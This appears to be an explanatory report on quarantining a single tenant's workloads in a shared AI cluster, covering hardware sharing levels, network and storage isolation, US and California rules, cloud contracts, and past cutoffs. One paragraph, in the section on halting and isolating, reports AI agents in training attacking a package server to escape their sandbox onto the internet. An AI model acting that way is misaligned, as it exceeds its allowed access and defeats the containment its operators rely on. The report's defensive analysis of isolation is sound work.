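# Quarantining one customer's workload in a shared AI cluster

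## What tenants share in an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of servers wired together so that one job can run on many of them at once. Each server holds several accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Cloud companies build these clusters and rent them out, usually to many customers at a time. A tenant is a customer whose workloads run on infrastructure shared with other customers, and the operator is the company that owns and runs that infrastructure. NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide*, written for companies that rent out NVIDIA hardware, uses both terms in much the same way. It adds that a tenant may sell its own services on top of what it rents, so a single tenant can have many users.

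Some operators are hyperscalers, meaning very large general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators, often as whole servers.

Quarantining a tenant means halting or isolating its workloads while the other tenants keep running. An operator might do this after a security breach, or because a government has ordered it to cut off a customer. Stopping one tenant is harder than shutting down the whole building at its main power switch, and how much harder depends on what that tenant shares with the others.

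### How a rented cluster is built

A common AI server holds eight GPUs alongside ordinary processors, memory, local drives and network cards. The server's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU connection. Newer designs extend NVLink beyond a single server. An NVL72 rack, for example, connects 72 GPUs, four on each of 18 trays. An administrator can divide such a rack into NVLink partitions, which are groups of GPUs that can exchange data over NVLink only with each other. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives an example of one rack split into two partitions of 36 GPUs each.

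Outside the server there are usually three more networks. The frontend network is Ethernet and links servers to storage, users and the internet. The backend fabric carries data between accelerators in different servers, over either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers. The backend is much faster. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes clusters in which each server had 3,200 gigabits per second of backend capacity and 200 to 400 on the frontend. A training job spread over many servers needs the backend at every step but needs the frontend mainly to load data and save its progress, so cutting only the frontend may leave the job running for some time.

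The management network carries the operator's own traffic. It connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer in each server that lets the operator switch the server off remotely. Tenants should not be able to reach it. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, part of the manual for the company's cluster-management software, lists the BMC among the things closed to every tenant. Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from a seller of network software, reports that some operators build the management network as separate Ethernet and others as an isolated part of the frontend. If management traffic runs over the frontend switches, a careless change to them in an emergency could cut the operator off from its remote power controls.

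Tenants' traffic often passes through the same switches, and operators keep it apart with labels and rules. These create virtual networks on Ethernet, while on InfiniBand a label called the partition key (P_Key) determines which adapters may communicate. Some servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, which can enforce network rules outside the tenant's operating system. NVIDIA describes the DPU as a security boundary rooted in hardware. Operators planning a quarantine cannot assume that a cluster has DPUs. Patel and Nishball advised new neoclouds in 2024 to leave them out to save money, but Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) observe in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that any neocloud built to NVIDIA's blueprint has them.

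NVIDIA's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service* distinguishes local drives, which the operator erases between tenants, from persistent storage, which servers reach over the network. Persistent storage holds training data and checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from which an interrupted job can resume. A tenant whose machines have all stopped may therefore still have everything it needs to start again elsewhere. Tenants are also more likely to share storage hardware than servers. Netris attributes this partly to limits on how many separate network connections a storage system can offer, so operators rely on network rules and the storage system's own access controls to separate tenants.

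The control plane sits above all this hardware and is the software that takes commands to create, change or stop resources. In NVIDIA's reference design, the public-facing part of the control plane checks customers' identities, enforces their quotas and meters their use. Separate services behind it manage computing, networks and storage. The control plane is the obvious place to start a quarantine, because operators normally issue commands there and its databases record the state of the machines. Every other tenant also depends on it, so an operator cannot simply turn it off.

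A cluster may have more than one control plane. A tenant with its own servers often runs a scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, to distribute jobs across them. The operator can then control the servers but may be unable to control a particular job on them. Where the operator provides Kubernetes, NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends a separate control plane for each tenant, so that one misbehaving tenant cannot interfere with another.

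### Four levels of sharing

Operators divide hardware because an undivided accelerator often sits partly idle. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how clouds run large language models, reports that giving entire GPUs to single services frequently uses up the memory while leaving computing capacity idle, or the reverse. Customers' needs range from less than one chip to a whole building of them.

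At the coarsest level, one tenant takes a whole building or cluster. It has the servers, the switches between them and usually the storage to itself. It may still share the operator's central software and staff, and the links to the outside world, with other tenants.

Tenants who rent whole servers in one cluster share its networks. Many of these rentals are bare metal, meaning that the tenant gets a physical server, usually with full administrator rights and no hypervisor. A hypervisor is software that divides one server into virtual machines and can pause or stop each of them. Without it, the operator loses a convenient way to stop a tenant's workload, but can still turn off the server through its baseboard management controller (BMC). This affects only that tenant, at least in an ordinary eight-GPU server. Tenants in a divided NVL72 rack also share NVLink switches and cooling.

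An operator can also divide one server between tenants, typically by giving each a virtual machine with several whole GPUs. NVIDIA calls this concurrent multitenancy, considers it inherently less secure than one tenant per server, and recommends avoiding it where possible. The tenants depend on the same processors, memory and hypervisor, and cutting the server's power stops them all. Containers, which package programs to run side by side on one operating system, separate tenants less than virtual machines do. Red Hat, a maker of operating-system and cloud software, notes that tenants in containers on the same host also share the system kernel, so a driver upgrade affects all of them at once.

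At the finest level, tenants share a single GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU in hardware into as many as seven instances. According to NVIDIA, each instance's processors have their own isolated path through the memory system. Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* lists support on chips from the older A100 to the newer GB200. Red Hat notes that tenants using MIG still share a GPU driver. In time-slicing, a cheaper alternative, workloads take turns on the same GPU, and Red Hat warns that this cannot guarantee full isolation between them.

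| Level of sharing | What the tenant has to itself | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant in a building or cluster | Servers, accelerators, network switches, usually storage | The operator's central control plane and staff; outside network links; power supply to the site |
| Whole servers on shared networks | Servers and everything inside them | Frontend and backend switches, storage systems, management network, control plane; in a divided rack, also NVLink switches and cooling |
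| One server divided between tenants | A virtual machine and, typically, whole GPUs | All of the above, plus the server's processors, memory, hypervisor, network cards, BMC and power supply |
| One accelerator divided between tenants | With MIG, fixed portions of computing units and memory; with time-slicing, only a turn | All of the above, plus the chip itself, its firmware and often its driver |

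The table describes typical arrangements, but clusters vary. For example, two tenants with whole servers may have separate storage systems if one has paid for its own.

### Which level customers rent

Large AI developers mostly rent bare metal, the top of the table. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis tested clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026, write that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters and generally give the neocloud operator read-only access. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds. This is an industry analyst's account, not a count of contracts, but it fits the incentives. According to NVIDIA, bare metal gives a tenant the best server-level isolation and significantly reduces the operator's access.

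Shutting down a cluster used by a single developer would harm few other customers, but the operator may be unable to log in to such a cluster, see what is running or stop a job cleanly. The contract presumably determines whether this restriction covers only the operating system or also the switches and the BMC. If it covers all of them, the operator would control only the building's power and cables.

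It is less clear what small customers rent. Some rent a virtual machine with a single GPU, which Nanos and colleagues found many providers selling. NVIDIA judges that virtual machines likely suit the majority of computing needs, because bare metal costs more to provide and to clean between customers, but this does not establish what customers buy. Smaller customers can rent whole servers too. Nanos and colleagues say that most GPU cloud providers give customers dedicated servers with administrator rights, and one of their own test clusters had only four servers. Among hyperscalers, AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists machines with eight GPUs and rack-scale systems with 36 or 72.

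So the tenant most likely to worry a government, a developer training a very capable model, probably shares the least with other tenants. Tenants on servers or chips split between customers each have less computing power, but they are the easiest for an operator to mishandle. A small allocation can also matter if an attacker has taken it over or if a larger customer uses it to control the rest of its machines.

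### Halting and isolating

A halt stops the tenant's computation. Isolation lets the computation continue but cuts it off from everything outside a set boundary.

Which of the two an operator needs depends on the source of the danger. If a tenant's machines are attacking other systems, isolating them can end the attack and preserve the contents of memory for investigators. But if a government objects to the computation itself, such as a training run it wants stopped, isolation is not enough, because the run continues.

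To halt a machine, the operator needs only one method that works. It can send a command to the hypervisor, if there is one, or cut the power through the baseboard management controller (BMC). If both fail, someone can unplug the machine. The operator must also find every machine the tenant is using and stop the tenant from starting new ones, but a server doesn't need guarding once its power is off.

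Isolating a tenant requires every boundary to hold, because one cannot substitute for another. A tenant cut off from the frontend network may still be able to send data over the backend fabric. Blocking both achieves little if the tenant can still pass files to an accomplice through a shared storage volume. The boundaries have to hold for as long as the tenant keeps running, possibly while someone inside looks for a gap.

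NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, a second page of that title for the same management software, describes Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink as three independent fabrics, each with its own way of separating tenants and its own check. The software marks a machine's configuration as synchronised only when every fabric matches its intended settings. Netris, which sells a remedy, warns that changes often take effect at different speeds on different fabrics, leaving isolation briefly incomplete.

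Suppose, for illustration, that every method of stopping a machine and every isolation boundary works 99 times out of 100, and that failures are independent. Two methods of stopping a machine would both fail once in 10,000 attempts. Isolation that depends on five boundaries would fail about once in 20 attempts, because the chance that all five hold is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 percent. Safety engineers call the chance that a safety function fails when needed its probability of failure on demand. The assumption of independence makes halting look more reliable than it is if both methods pass through the same control plane, where one fault can defeat both.

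A computation that keeps running can find the weak point in a boundary, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents in training there had no internet access but could reach Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. An agent first attacked that server on 8 May, and by 26 May agents had used it to get onto the internet. The sandbox was inside one company and didn't separate tenants, but a quarantine that leaves a tenant running with access to a shared service would face the same problem.

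### The example cluster

A single hypothetical cluster can illustrate a quarantine at each level of sharing. It has 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers of eight, plus one NVL72 rack with another 72. In 2024, Patel and Nishball also used 128 servers and 1,024 GPUs as their standard case for a newer neocloud. This is a modest size, since some neoclouds were already planning hundreds of thousands of GPUs for OpenAI alone.

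The operator has to quarantine tenant B. Two other tenants, C and D, share hardware with it.

| Tenant | Holding | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| B | 32 whole servers | 256 |
| B | Half of the NVL72 rack | 36 |
| B | A virtual machine on a server shared with C | 4 |
| B | Two of seven MIG instances on one GPU | Part of one |
| C | Seven whole servers | 56 |
| C | The rest of the server shared with B | 4 |
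| D | The other half of the NVL72 rack | 36 |

B holds 296 whole GPUs, about 27 percent of the cluster's 1,096, and part of another. Other tenants hold the remaining five instances on that GPU. Few real customers would rent in all of these ways, but the example combines them because each poses a different problem.

The 32 whole servers are the simplest to quarantine because the operator can switch them off without taking a GPU from anyone else. Isolating them, however, means changing settings on networks and storage that other tenants use.

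In the rack, an NVLink partition separates B's GPUs from D's. NVIDIA cautions that such a partition does not isolate the other networks or the storage, so B's half could still communicate through them. D depends on the same NVLink switches as B, so those switches have to keep working.

The MIG instances account for very little computing power, but they are on a chip that B shares with other customers. Switching off the server that contains the chip would stop those customers' work as well as B's.

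The harm from a quarantine is easiest to underestimate on the shared server. C runs one synchronous job on its four GPUs there and the 56 in its whole servers. All 60 must exchange results before any can start the next step, so if four stop, the other 56 wait or the job crashes. Collateral loss is the computing time that other tenants lose because of a quarantine, measured in GPU-hours. If the shared server lost power for one hour, C would lose at least 60 GPU-hours, although only four of its GPUs would be without power.

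## Orders to cut off one customer, and cases where it was done

Governments have written more about which customers a cloud company may serve than about how it should stop serving one. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of very large clusters to be able to shut down a customer's computing, but the governor vetoed it. A United States export rule in force since 19 November 2026 can require an operator to withdraw computing power from particular customers. Neither measure would require the operator to prove by testing beforehand that it can stop one tenant and leave the rest running.

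Cloud companies have nevertheless cut off individual customers, usually under their own contracts. At least one of them did so by accident.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

SB 1047 mainly concerned the developers of "covered models", which it defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, but Section 22604 applied to the companies that rent computers to those developers. Under the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), these companies had new duties once a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to identify the customer and its source of payment, ask whether it meant to train a covered model, and log the internet addresses from which the customer administered its machines. They also had to keep records for seven years and give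 them to the state's Attorney General on request.

The last duty on the list was to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any computing the customer was using to train or run models it controlled. In an earlier draft, from June 2024, the duty covered only resources used to train a covered model, according to the analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The later wording added machines that run finished models and applied whether or not the model was a covered one. This would have made the operator's job easier in one respect, because it could have stopped all of a customer's jobs without working out which one was dangerous.

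The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of a covered model, its derivatives and its training, so isolating the customer would not have been enough. Section 22604, however, described stopping resources rather than models, so the text does not make clear whether an operator would also have had to switch off the customer's storage.

Few operators would have had to ask, because the section applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. NVIDIA rates its H100, a widely rented GPU, at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so a cluster would have needed roughly 50,000 of them. The example cluster is about forty times too small if its ordinary servers hold H100s.

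The test for customers was vaguer, because the bill did not specify how quickly the resources had to be able to train a covered model. Tenant B's 296 GPUs, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would need more than twenty years to perform 10^26 operations. Presumably nobody would call that sufficient, but the bill set no cutoff between three months and twenty years.

The bill also required little proof that cluster operators were complying. Developers had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but the audit covered only their own duties, not the operators' duties in section 22604. Operators only had to write policies, consider industry best practice and keep records. The bill set no deadline for a "prompt" shutdown, did not require a drill, and gave operators no instructions about other tenants. Developers had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure,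 but operators of shared clusters had no matching duty.

An operator that ignored the section risked a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. At two dollars per GPU-hour, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would earn $50,000 in half an hour. The Attorney General could also sue for an injunction, which might have mattered more to operators than the fines, but the bill gave no official the power to directly order an operator to shut off a customer's machines.

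Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, places its duties on developers and does not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement for cluster operators.

### The proposal to restrict particular accounts

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks already verify theirs. Providers would also have needed a procedure for customers whose identity they could not verify, including when to refuse or close an account.

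The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or set conditions on accounts when foreign persons were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could have applied either measure to a named foreign person or to accounts in a whole foreign jurisdiction, but would first have had to consider the burden on providers and the effect on legitimate business.

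Of the measures described here, this proposal came closest to a government order against one named tenant. But it concerned the account, and closing an account is only part of a quarantine. A tenant with administrator rights on 32 bare-metal servers may keep computing after its login to the operator's website stops working. The proposal left the provider to find and stop the machines behind the account. It could also have imposed conditions short of a ban, so a provider might have had to restrict what a customer did without ending its service.

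Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 and had issued no final rule by the change of administration in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that supported the proposed duty to report foreign customers' large training runs. He left in place the January 2021 order that supported the proposal's powers over identification and accounts. Because the rule was only proposed, it did not require cloud companies to restrict any account.

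### The 2026 rule on remote access to chips

American export controls traditionally concern where a chip goes, so a Chinese company that could not import advanced GPUs might still rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised that supplying computing capacity was not in itself an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

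BIS moved away from that position in stages. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to foreign cloud companies could require a licence if the chips were used to train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the licence requirement depended on existing rules about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and on what the supplier knew. A year later the agency was still reluctant to interrupt running data centres. Its guidance of 31 May said that bona fide operators did not have to stop their ongoing activities "until further notice" (BIS, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator.

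BIS gave further notice on 16 November 2026 by releasing an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives the publication date as 19 November and describes the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

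The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre begins using chips it already has to provide that much power to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer requiring authorisation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt.

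#### How to count 12 million

The licence requirement starts above 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounded figure of 750, credited to the news site TechCrunch.

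It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. By NVIDIA's published figures, each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 rack has a TPP of about 40,000, so four racks would stay just below 12 million and a fifth would exceed it. WilmerHale considers the threshold low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order without a licence.

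Suppose the example cluster is outside the United States and tenant B belongs to a restricted company. If B's ordinary servers hold H100s and its rack holds GB200s, B has about 5.6 million TPP, less than half the threshold. On these facts alone, the operator would not need a licence to keep serving B. TPP measures the speed of the hardware, not the amount of work done on it, so B's total is the same whether it trains a model around the clock or leaves its machines idle.

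The answer could change if B rents elsewhere, because the rule adds together capacity at "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected so that they operate as a single pooled resource. The connection can be physical or digital. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions sites that balance workloads between them or replicate data. Another 500 H100s at a linked site would take B to about 13.5 million. The operator of the example cluster can't tell from its own inventory whether it needs a licence, at least if another site works as part of the same pool.

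It is less clear whether the operator must add different customers together. National Law Review describes a threshold for access provided to or for "a company", while WilmerHale writes of the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive. Three unrelated restricted tenants with 300 H100s each would be well below 12 million if counted separately but above it if counted together. Katten advises operators to track computing power by customer group, which fits counting them separately. A cautious operator would keep both separate and combined totals until BIS settles this, because if customers are counted together, the arrival of one small tenant could create a licensing problem for all three.

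Holland & Knight report that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. If an operator cannot answer questions about its customers, its suppliers must presume that the data centre has a prohibited use unless they can resolve the doubt. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. But Katten notes that the rule's introduction appears to contradict this exemption, because it gives operators of such systems 90 days before they too need a licence.

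#### What happens after 90 days

A data centre already providing this much computing power to restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect if it wants to continue. Katten advises counting from publication, not from the announcement three days earlier. Ninety days from 19 November 2026 is 17 February 2027.

A licence must be in place by 17 February, and BIS reviews applications case by case. An operator still waiting for a decision on that date would presumably have to cut the customer off or reduce its allocation. Reduction might be enough, since the licence requirement applies only above the threshold. A restricted tenant with 1,000 H100s could give up about 250 and keep the rest. Removing part of a tenant is more delicate than removing all of it, particularly if one training job uses every server.

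Isolation seems a poor way to comply. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. If the operator cut the tenant's connections but let its training run continue, the tenant would temporarily lose access, but the machines would still be working for it. Halting the run would avoid a dispute over whether that breaks the rule.

The legal force of the deadline is uncertain. WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for existing services would lift. This matters because the rule covers installed chips by treating a change of use as a transfer, and a customer already using the chips before November has not changed its use. WilmerHale also doubt whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of the rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has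 not passed it. An operator facing the loss of a large customer, or the customer itself, would have grounds to go to court.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same 90-day period for existing services above the threshold. That is ample time for a planned departure, because the operator can warn the customer, let it save its work and reclaim the servers between jobs. If an operator met such a deadline, a government would learn little about whether that operator could stop a hostile tenant in ten minutes.

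The same rule also lets BIS notify a company individually that it needs a licence to supply specified items to certain persons or destinations, which could be faster. Such a letter could name the customer, so the operator would not have to decide whether the threshold applied. But WilmerHale describes this as a power over exports of items, and it is unclear whether a letter could stop a tenant already running on chips delivered years before.

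#### Whether operators must test a shutdown

The November rule requires operators to know their customers and, in some cases, to stop serving them without a licence. The law firms' accounts mention no requirement to rehearse a cutoff, to complete one within minutes or hours, or to show that other tenants would keep running. An operator could comply by shutting down the entire data centre, though it would have strong commercial reasons not to.

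BIS could in principle require more by making a tested single-tenant shutdown a condition of a licence. It has already used licensing to regulate how data centres are run. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made customer checks intended to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition of some chip exports. Of the measures described here, the only one in force gives operators a reason to build a single-tenant shutdown but does not require them to test it, and the only one that expressly required the capability never became law.

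### What the contracts allow

Without a government order, an operator needs a contractual right to cut off a tenant. The large cloud companies give themselves broad rights to do this. Under Google Cloud's standard terms in 2024, a customer that broke the acceptable-use policy generally had 24 hours to correct the problem after Google asked. Google could suspend the customer immediately if it reasonably believed the customer's use might harm the service or other customers, if it suspected unauthorised access, or if the law required immediate suspension.

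Amazon's standard customer agreement at that time allowed the company to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer posed a security risk, could harm other customers' systems or could expose Amazon to liability. Both companies could suspend all or part of a customer's use. Partial suspension matters for a quarantine because an operator may want to stop a tenant's machines but preserve its storage for investigators.

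These are standard terms, and a developer renting thousands of GPUs would probably negotiate its own. In response to the November rule, Katten recommend that data-centre operators write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts, and ban resale to restricted companies. This advice suggests that some operators don't yet have such clauses. An operator that has promised a customer uninterrupted use of a bare-metal cluster, with no right to suspend it on suspicion, might have to either breach the contract or leave a dangerous workload running until a court or an agency acts.

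A suspension clause in tenant B's contract also doesn't cover B's neighbours. It may protect the operator from a claim by B, but if the operator switches off a server that B shares with tenant C, C can still complain that it lost service despite doing nothing wrong. The operator would then have to rely on its contract with C.

### Four cases

The best-documented deliberate cutoff of a single cloud customer was announced about seven weeks after a press report. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud on a very large scale. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence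 ministry.

According to Smith, Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Its reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and did not look at the customer's content. The company then disabled specified subscriptions, the units its cloud uses to group and bill a customer's resources, and left the ministry's other services running, including cybersecurity.

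Microsoft was evidently able to cut off one part of one customer, but it was much less successful at acting before the customer could respond. The *Guardian* reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. If so, Microsoft disabled the storage weeks after the data had gone. An operator whose investigation took a similar time would have to consider freezing the tenant's data before knowing whether the suspicion was correct.

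In June 2026, Anthropic needed to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models but could not single them out on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. These were users of a model, not tenants of a cluster, and no servers had to be separated. The difficulty was identifying whom to exclude, because an account may show an email address, a payment card and a country of connection without establishing the user's nationality. A cluster operator could face a similar problem if told to stop every tenant that a particular foreign company controls, which is harder than stopping a named tenant. Even with perfect control over its machines, the operator could be unable to carry out that order selectively if it did not know which tenants the company controlled.

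Cutting off one customer can also affect many other people. In 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts applications for other software developers. Any application that Railway ran for someone else in that account depended on it, even though the application's owner had no contract with Google. An operator that counts only its direct tenants would record such a suspension as affecting one customer. If B sold services in the same way, its 296 GPUs would be a poor guide to how many businesses a quarantine would interrupt.

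In early May 2024, Google Cloud's systems accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper ran many of its systems in this private cloud, a set of machines that Google reserved for it. Members could not get into their accounts for about a week.

Google traced the deletion to a mistake made a year earlier. Its staff had set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The software set the term to a default of one year, then automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google's systems sent warnings only for deletions that customers requested.

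The two published accounts of the damage differ. In a joint statement during the outage, UniSuper and Google Cloud said that UniSuper had kept copies in two geographies and that the deletion had removed both. Google later said the deletion affected one of UniSuper's several private clouds, in a single region but across two zones, which are separate groups of facilities within a region. In both accounts, duplication failed to protect UniSuper from a single entry in the control plane. Backups survived, some in Google's storage service and some with another provider, and the two companies used them to rebuild the systems over several days.

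The deletion removed one customer's machines, and Google reported that no other customer lost service. Judged only by its effect on other tenants, it was almost a perfect quarantine. But the customer had done nothing wrong, and reversing the deletion took both companies days of work. An operator that stops machines and keeps their disks can reverse such a mistake much faster than one that deletes them.

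## Finding everything the tenant runs

An order to quarantine a customer will probably name a company, but to carry it out the operator needs serial numbers, network ports, storage volumes and login keys. It may have no single database that links all of these to the company's name. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates machines and bills for them, but that every provider must have internal systems that record this accurately. The general procedure below relies on those systems, and its details will differ between operators.

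### From a name to a list of machines

The operator starts with its contracts and the identity documents it collected when the customer signed up. These show which legal entity the operator does business with, and it may be a subsidiary that the order doesn't mention. That entity has one or more accounts, and each account usually contains projects, which group resources for billing and permissions. The control plane's database lists the clusters, virtual machines and servers in each project.

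At this point the operator has only database entries and must still match them to hardware. The hypervisor's records show which physical server runs each virtual machine. An asset register gives that server's position in the building and the address of its BMC. On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager records which adapters belong to each partition key.

| What the operator needs | Where the record usually is | How the record can mislead |
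|---|---|---|
| Legal entity and owners | Contract and identity checks | The order names a parent company but a subsidiary signed the contract |
| Accounts and projects | Identity and billing systems | A second account has a different name or payment card |
| Servers and virtual machines | Control plane and hypervisor | Staff assigned a machine by hand and never entered it |
| Location, serial number and BMC address | Asset register | A technician swapped a failed server |
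| Network adapters | Switches and subnet manager | An old adapter's entry remains after its replacement |
| GPUs and MIG instances | Driver on the server, or the scheduler | Instances change when the server restarts |
| Storage volumes and copies | Storage system | Volumes outlive the machines that used them |
| Internet addresses | Address-management software | An address passes from one tenant to another |
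| Credentials | Identity system | The tenant created its own keys inside its servers |

Many disagreements between these records have ordinary causes. When a server fails at night, the tenant's job may move to a spare before anyone updates the asset register. Bills can also be too coarse to show which machines a tenant is using. According to Heim and colleagues, providers charge for on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, and for reserved ones in days to months. A monthly bill may therefore show that a tenant reserved 32 servers but not which 32 it is using today.

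A disagreement can also mean that the separation between tenants has failed. In 2026 tests of cloud providers, Nanos and colleagues found InfiniBand keys that were missing or misconfigured and storage systems that did not properly enforce volume permissions. At one provider, they used two tenants of their own to show that a series of flaws let one tenant run code on the other's machines. A hostile tenant that did the same would control machines that the operator's records correctly assign to someone else.

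The operator can catch some omissions by also starting from the hardware and accounting for every machine. The example cluster has 128 ordinary servers and 18 trays in its NVL72 rack. Each of these 146 machines must be assigned to B, assigned to another tenant, shared by several tenants, idle, or under repair. If the groups don't add up to 146, the operator has missed something. Power readings provide another check, because a server draws considerably more power when working than when idle. If the control plane lists a server as idle but its power use is close to the maximum, somebody is probably using it.

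When two records conflict, the operator has to consider who a mistake would harm. If the control plane lists a server as idle but a switch shows it exchanging data with B's machines, stopping it is unlikely to hurt anyone else. If the control plane instead assigns that server to C, the operator needs to check before cutting the power.

### Tenant B's list

For tenant B, the procedure should produce a list like the one below if B has two accounts and the whole servers and the rack have one backend adapter per GPU, which is common.

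| B's holding | Hardware to identify | Other records to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 32 whole servers | 32 servers and their BMCs, 256 GPUs, 256 backend adapters | Partition keys, frontend addresses, local drives |
| Half of the NVL72 rack | Nine trays and their BMCs, 36 GPUs, 36 backend adapters | The NVLink partition |
| Virtual machine beside C's | The host server and the four GPUs assigned to B | The virtual machine's identifier, virtual disk and network ports |
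| Two MIG instances | The host server and the GPU that B shares | Both instance identifiers and the program using each |
| Storage | The systems that hold B's data | Training data, checkpoints, backups, access permissions |
| Two accounts | None directly | Projects, users, login keys and keys for the control plane |

B's work uses 34 ordinary servers and nine trays, but B has only 32 of the servers to itself. An operator that searches for servers assigned to B could easily miss the other two, because its database may list them as shared machines with no single tenant.

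Suppose it misses the MIG instances. The operator could truthfully report that it had stopped all 296 of B's whole GPUs while two-sevenths of another kept running. That is roughly 0.1 percent of B's computing power, far too little to continue a large training run. But a program on one of those instances may have a key to B's storage, and it could spend the next few hours copying checkpoints to another provider. Power readings probably wouldn't reveal the program. NVIDIA rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so two-sevenths of one would use about 200 watts in a server that can draw around 10 kilowatts.

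Missing the second account could leave much more running. Suppose one of B's research groups opened it with a separate payment card and uses it to rent eight of the 32 servers. If the operator stops only the first account, 64 GPUs, about 22 percent of B's total, keep running. If both accounts can open the same checkpoints, B's staff can resume an interrupted training run on those 64. A run that needed ten more days on 256 GPUs would need about forty, if its speed fell in proportion to the number of GPUs and the model still fit in memory.

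To catch this mistake, the operator has to notice that two customers are the same. Counting machines wouldn't reveal it, because the records assign the eight servers to a customer. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of the personal information they give a provider, but can hardly alter the provider's own record of which hardware they used and for how long. They also treat traffic between machines as a sign that the machines are working on the same job. A shared checkpoint volume or steady traffic over the backend fabric is therefore better evidence that two customers are the same than a similar company name, though it isn't proof, since two separate companies may work on a project together.

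### Resellers and hidden customers

If B is a reseller that rents out its servers to other companies, the operator's records show only B, and only B knows whose job is on which machine. An operator with an order against one of B's customers can ask B for help, which may alert that customer, or it can stop everything B runs, including the work of customers the order doesn't concern.

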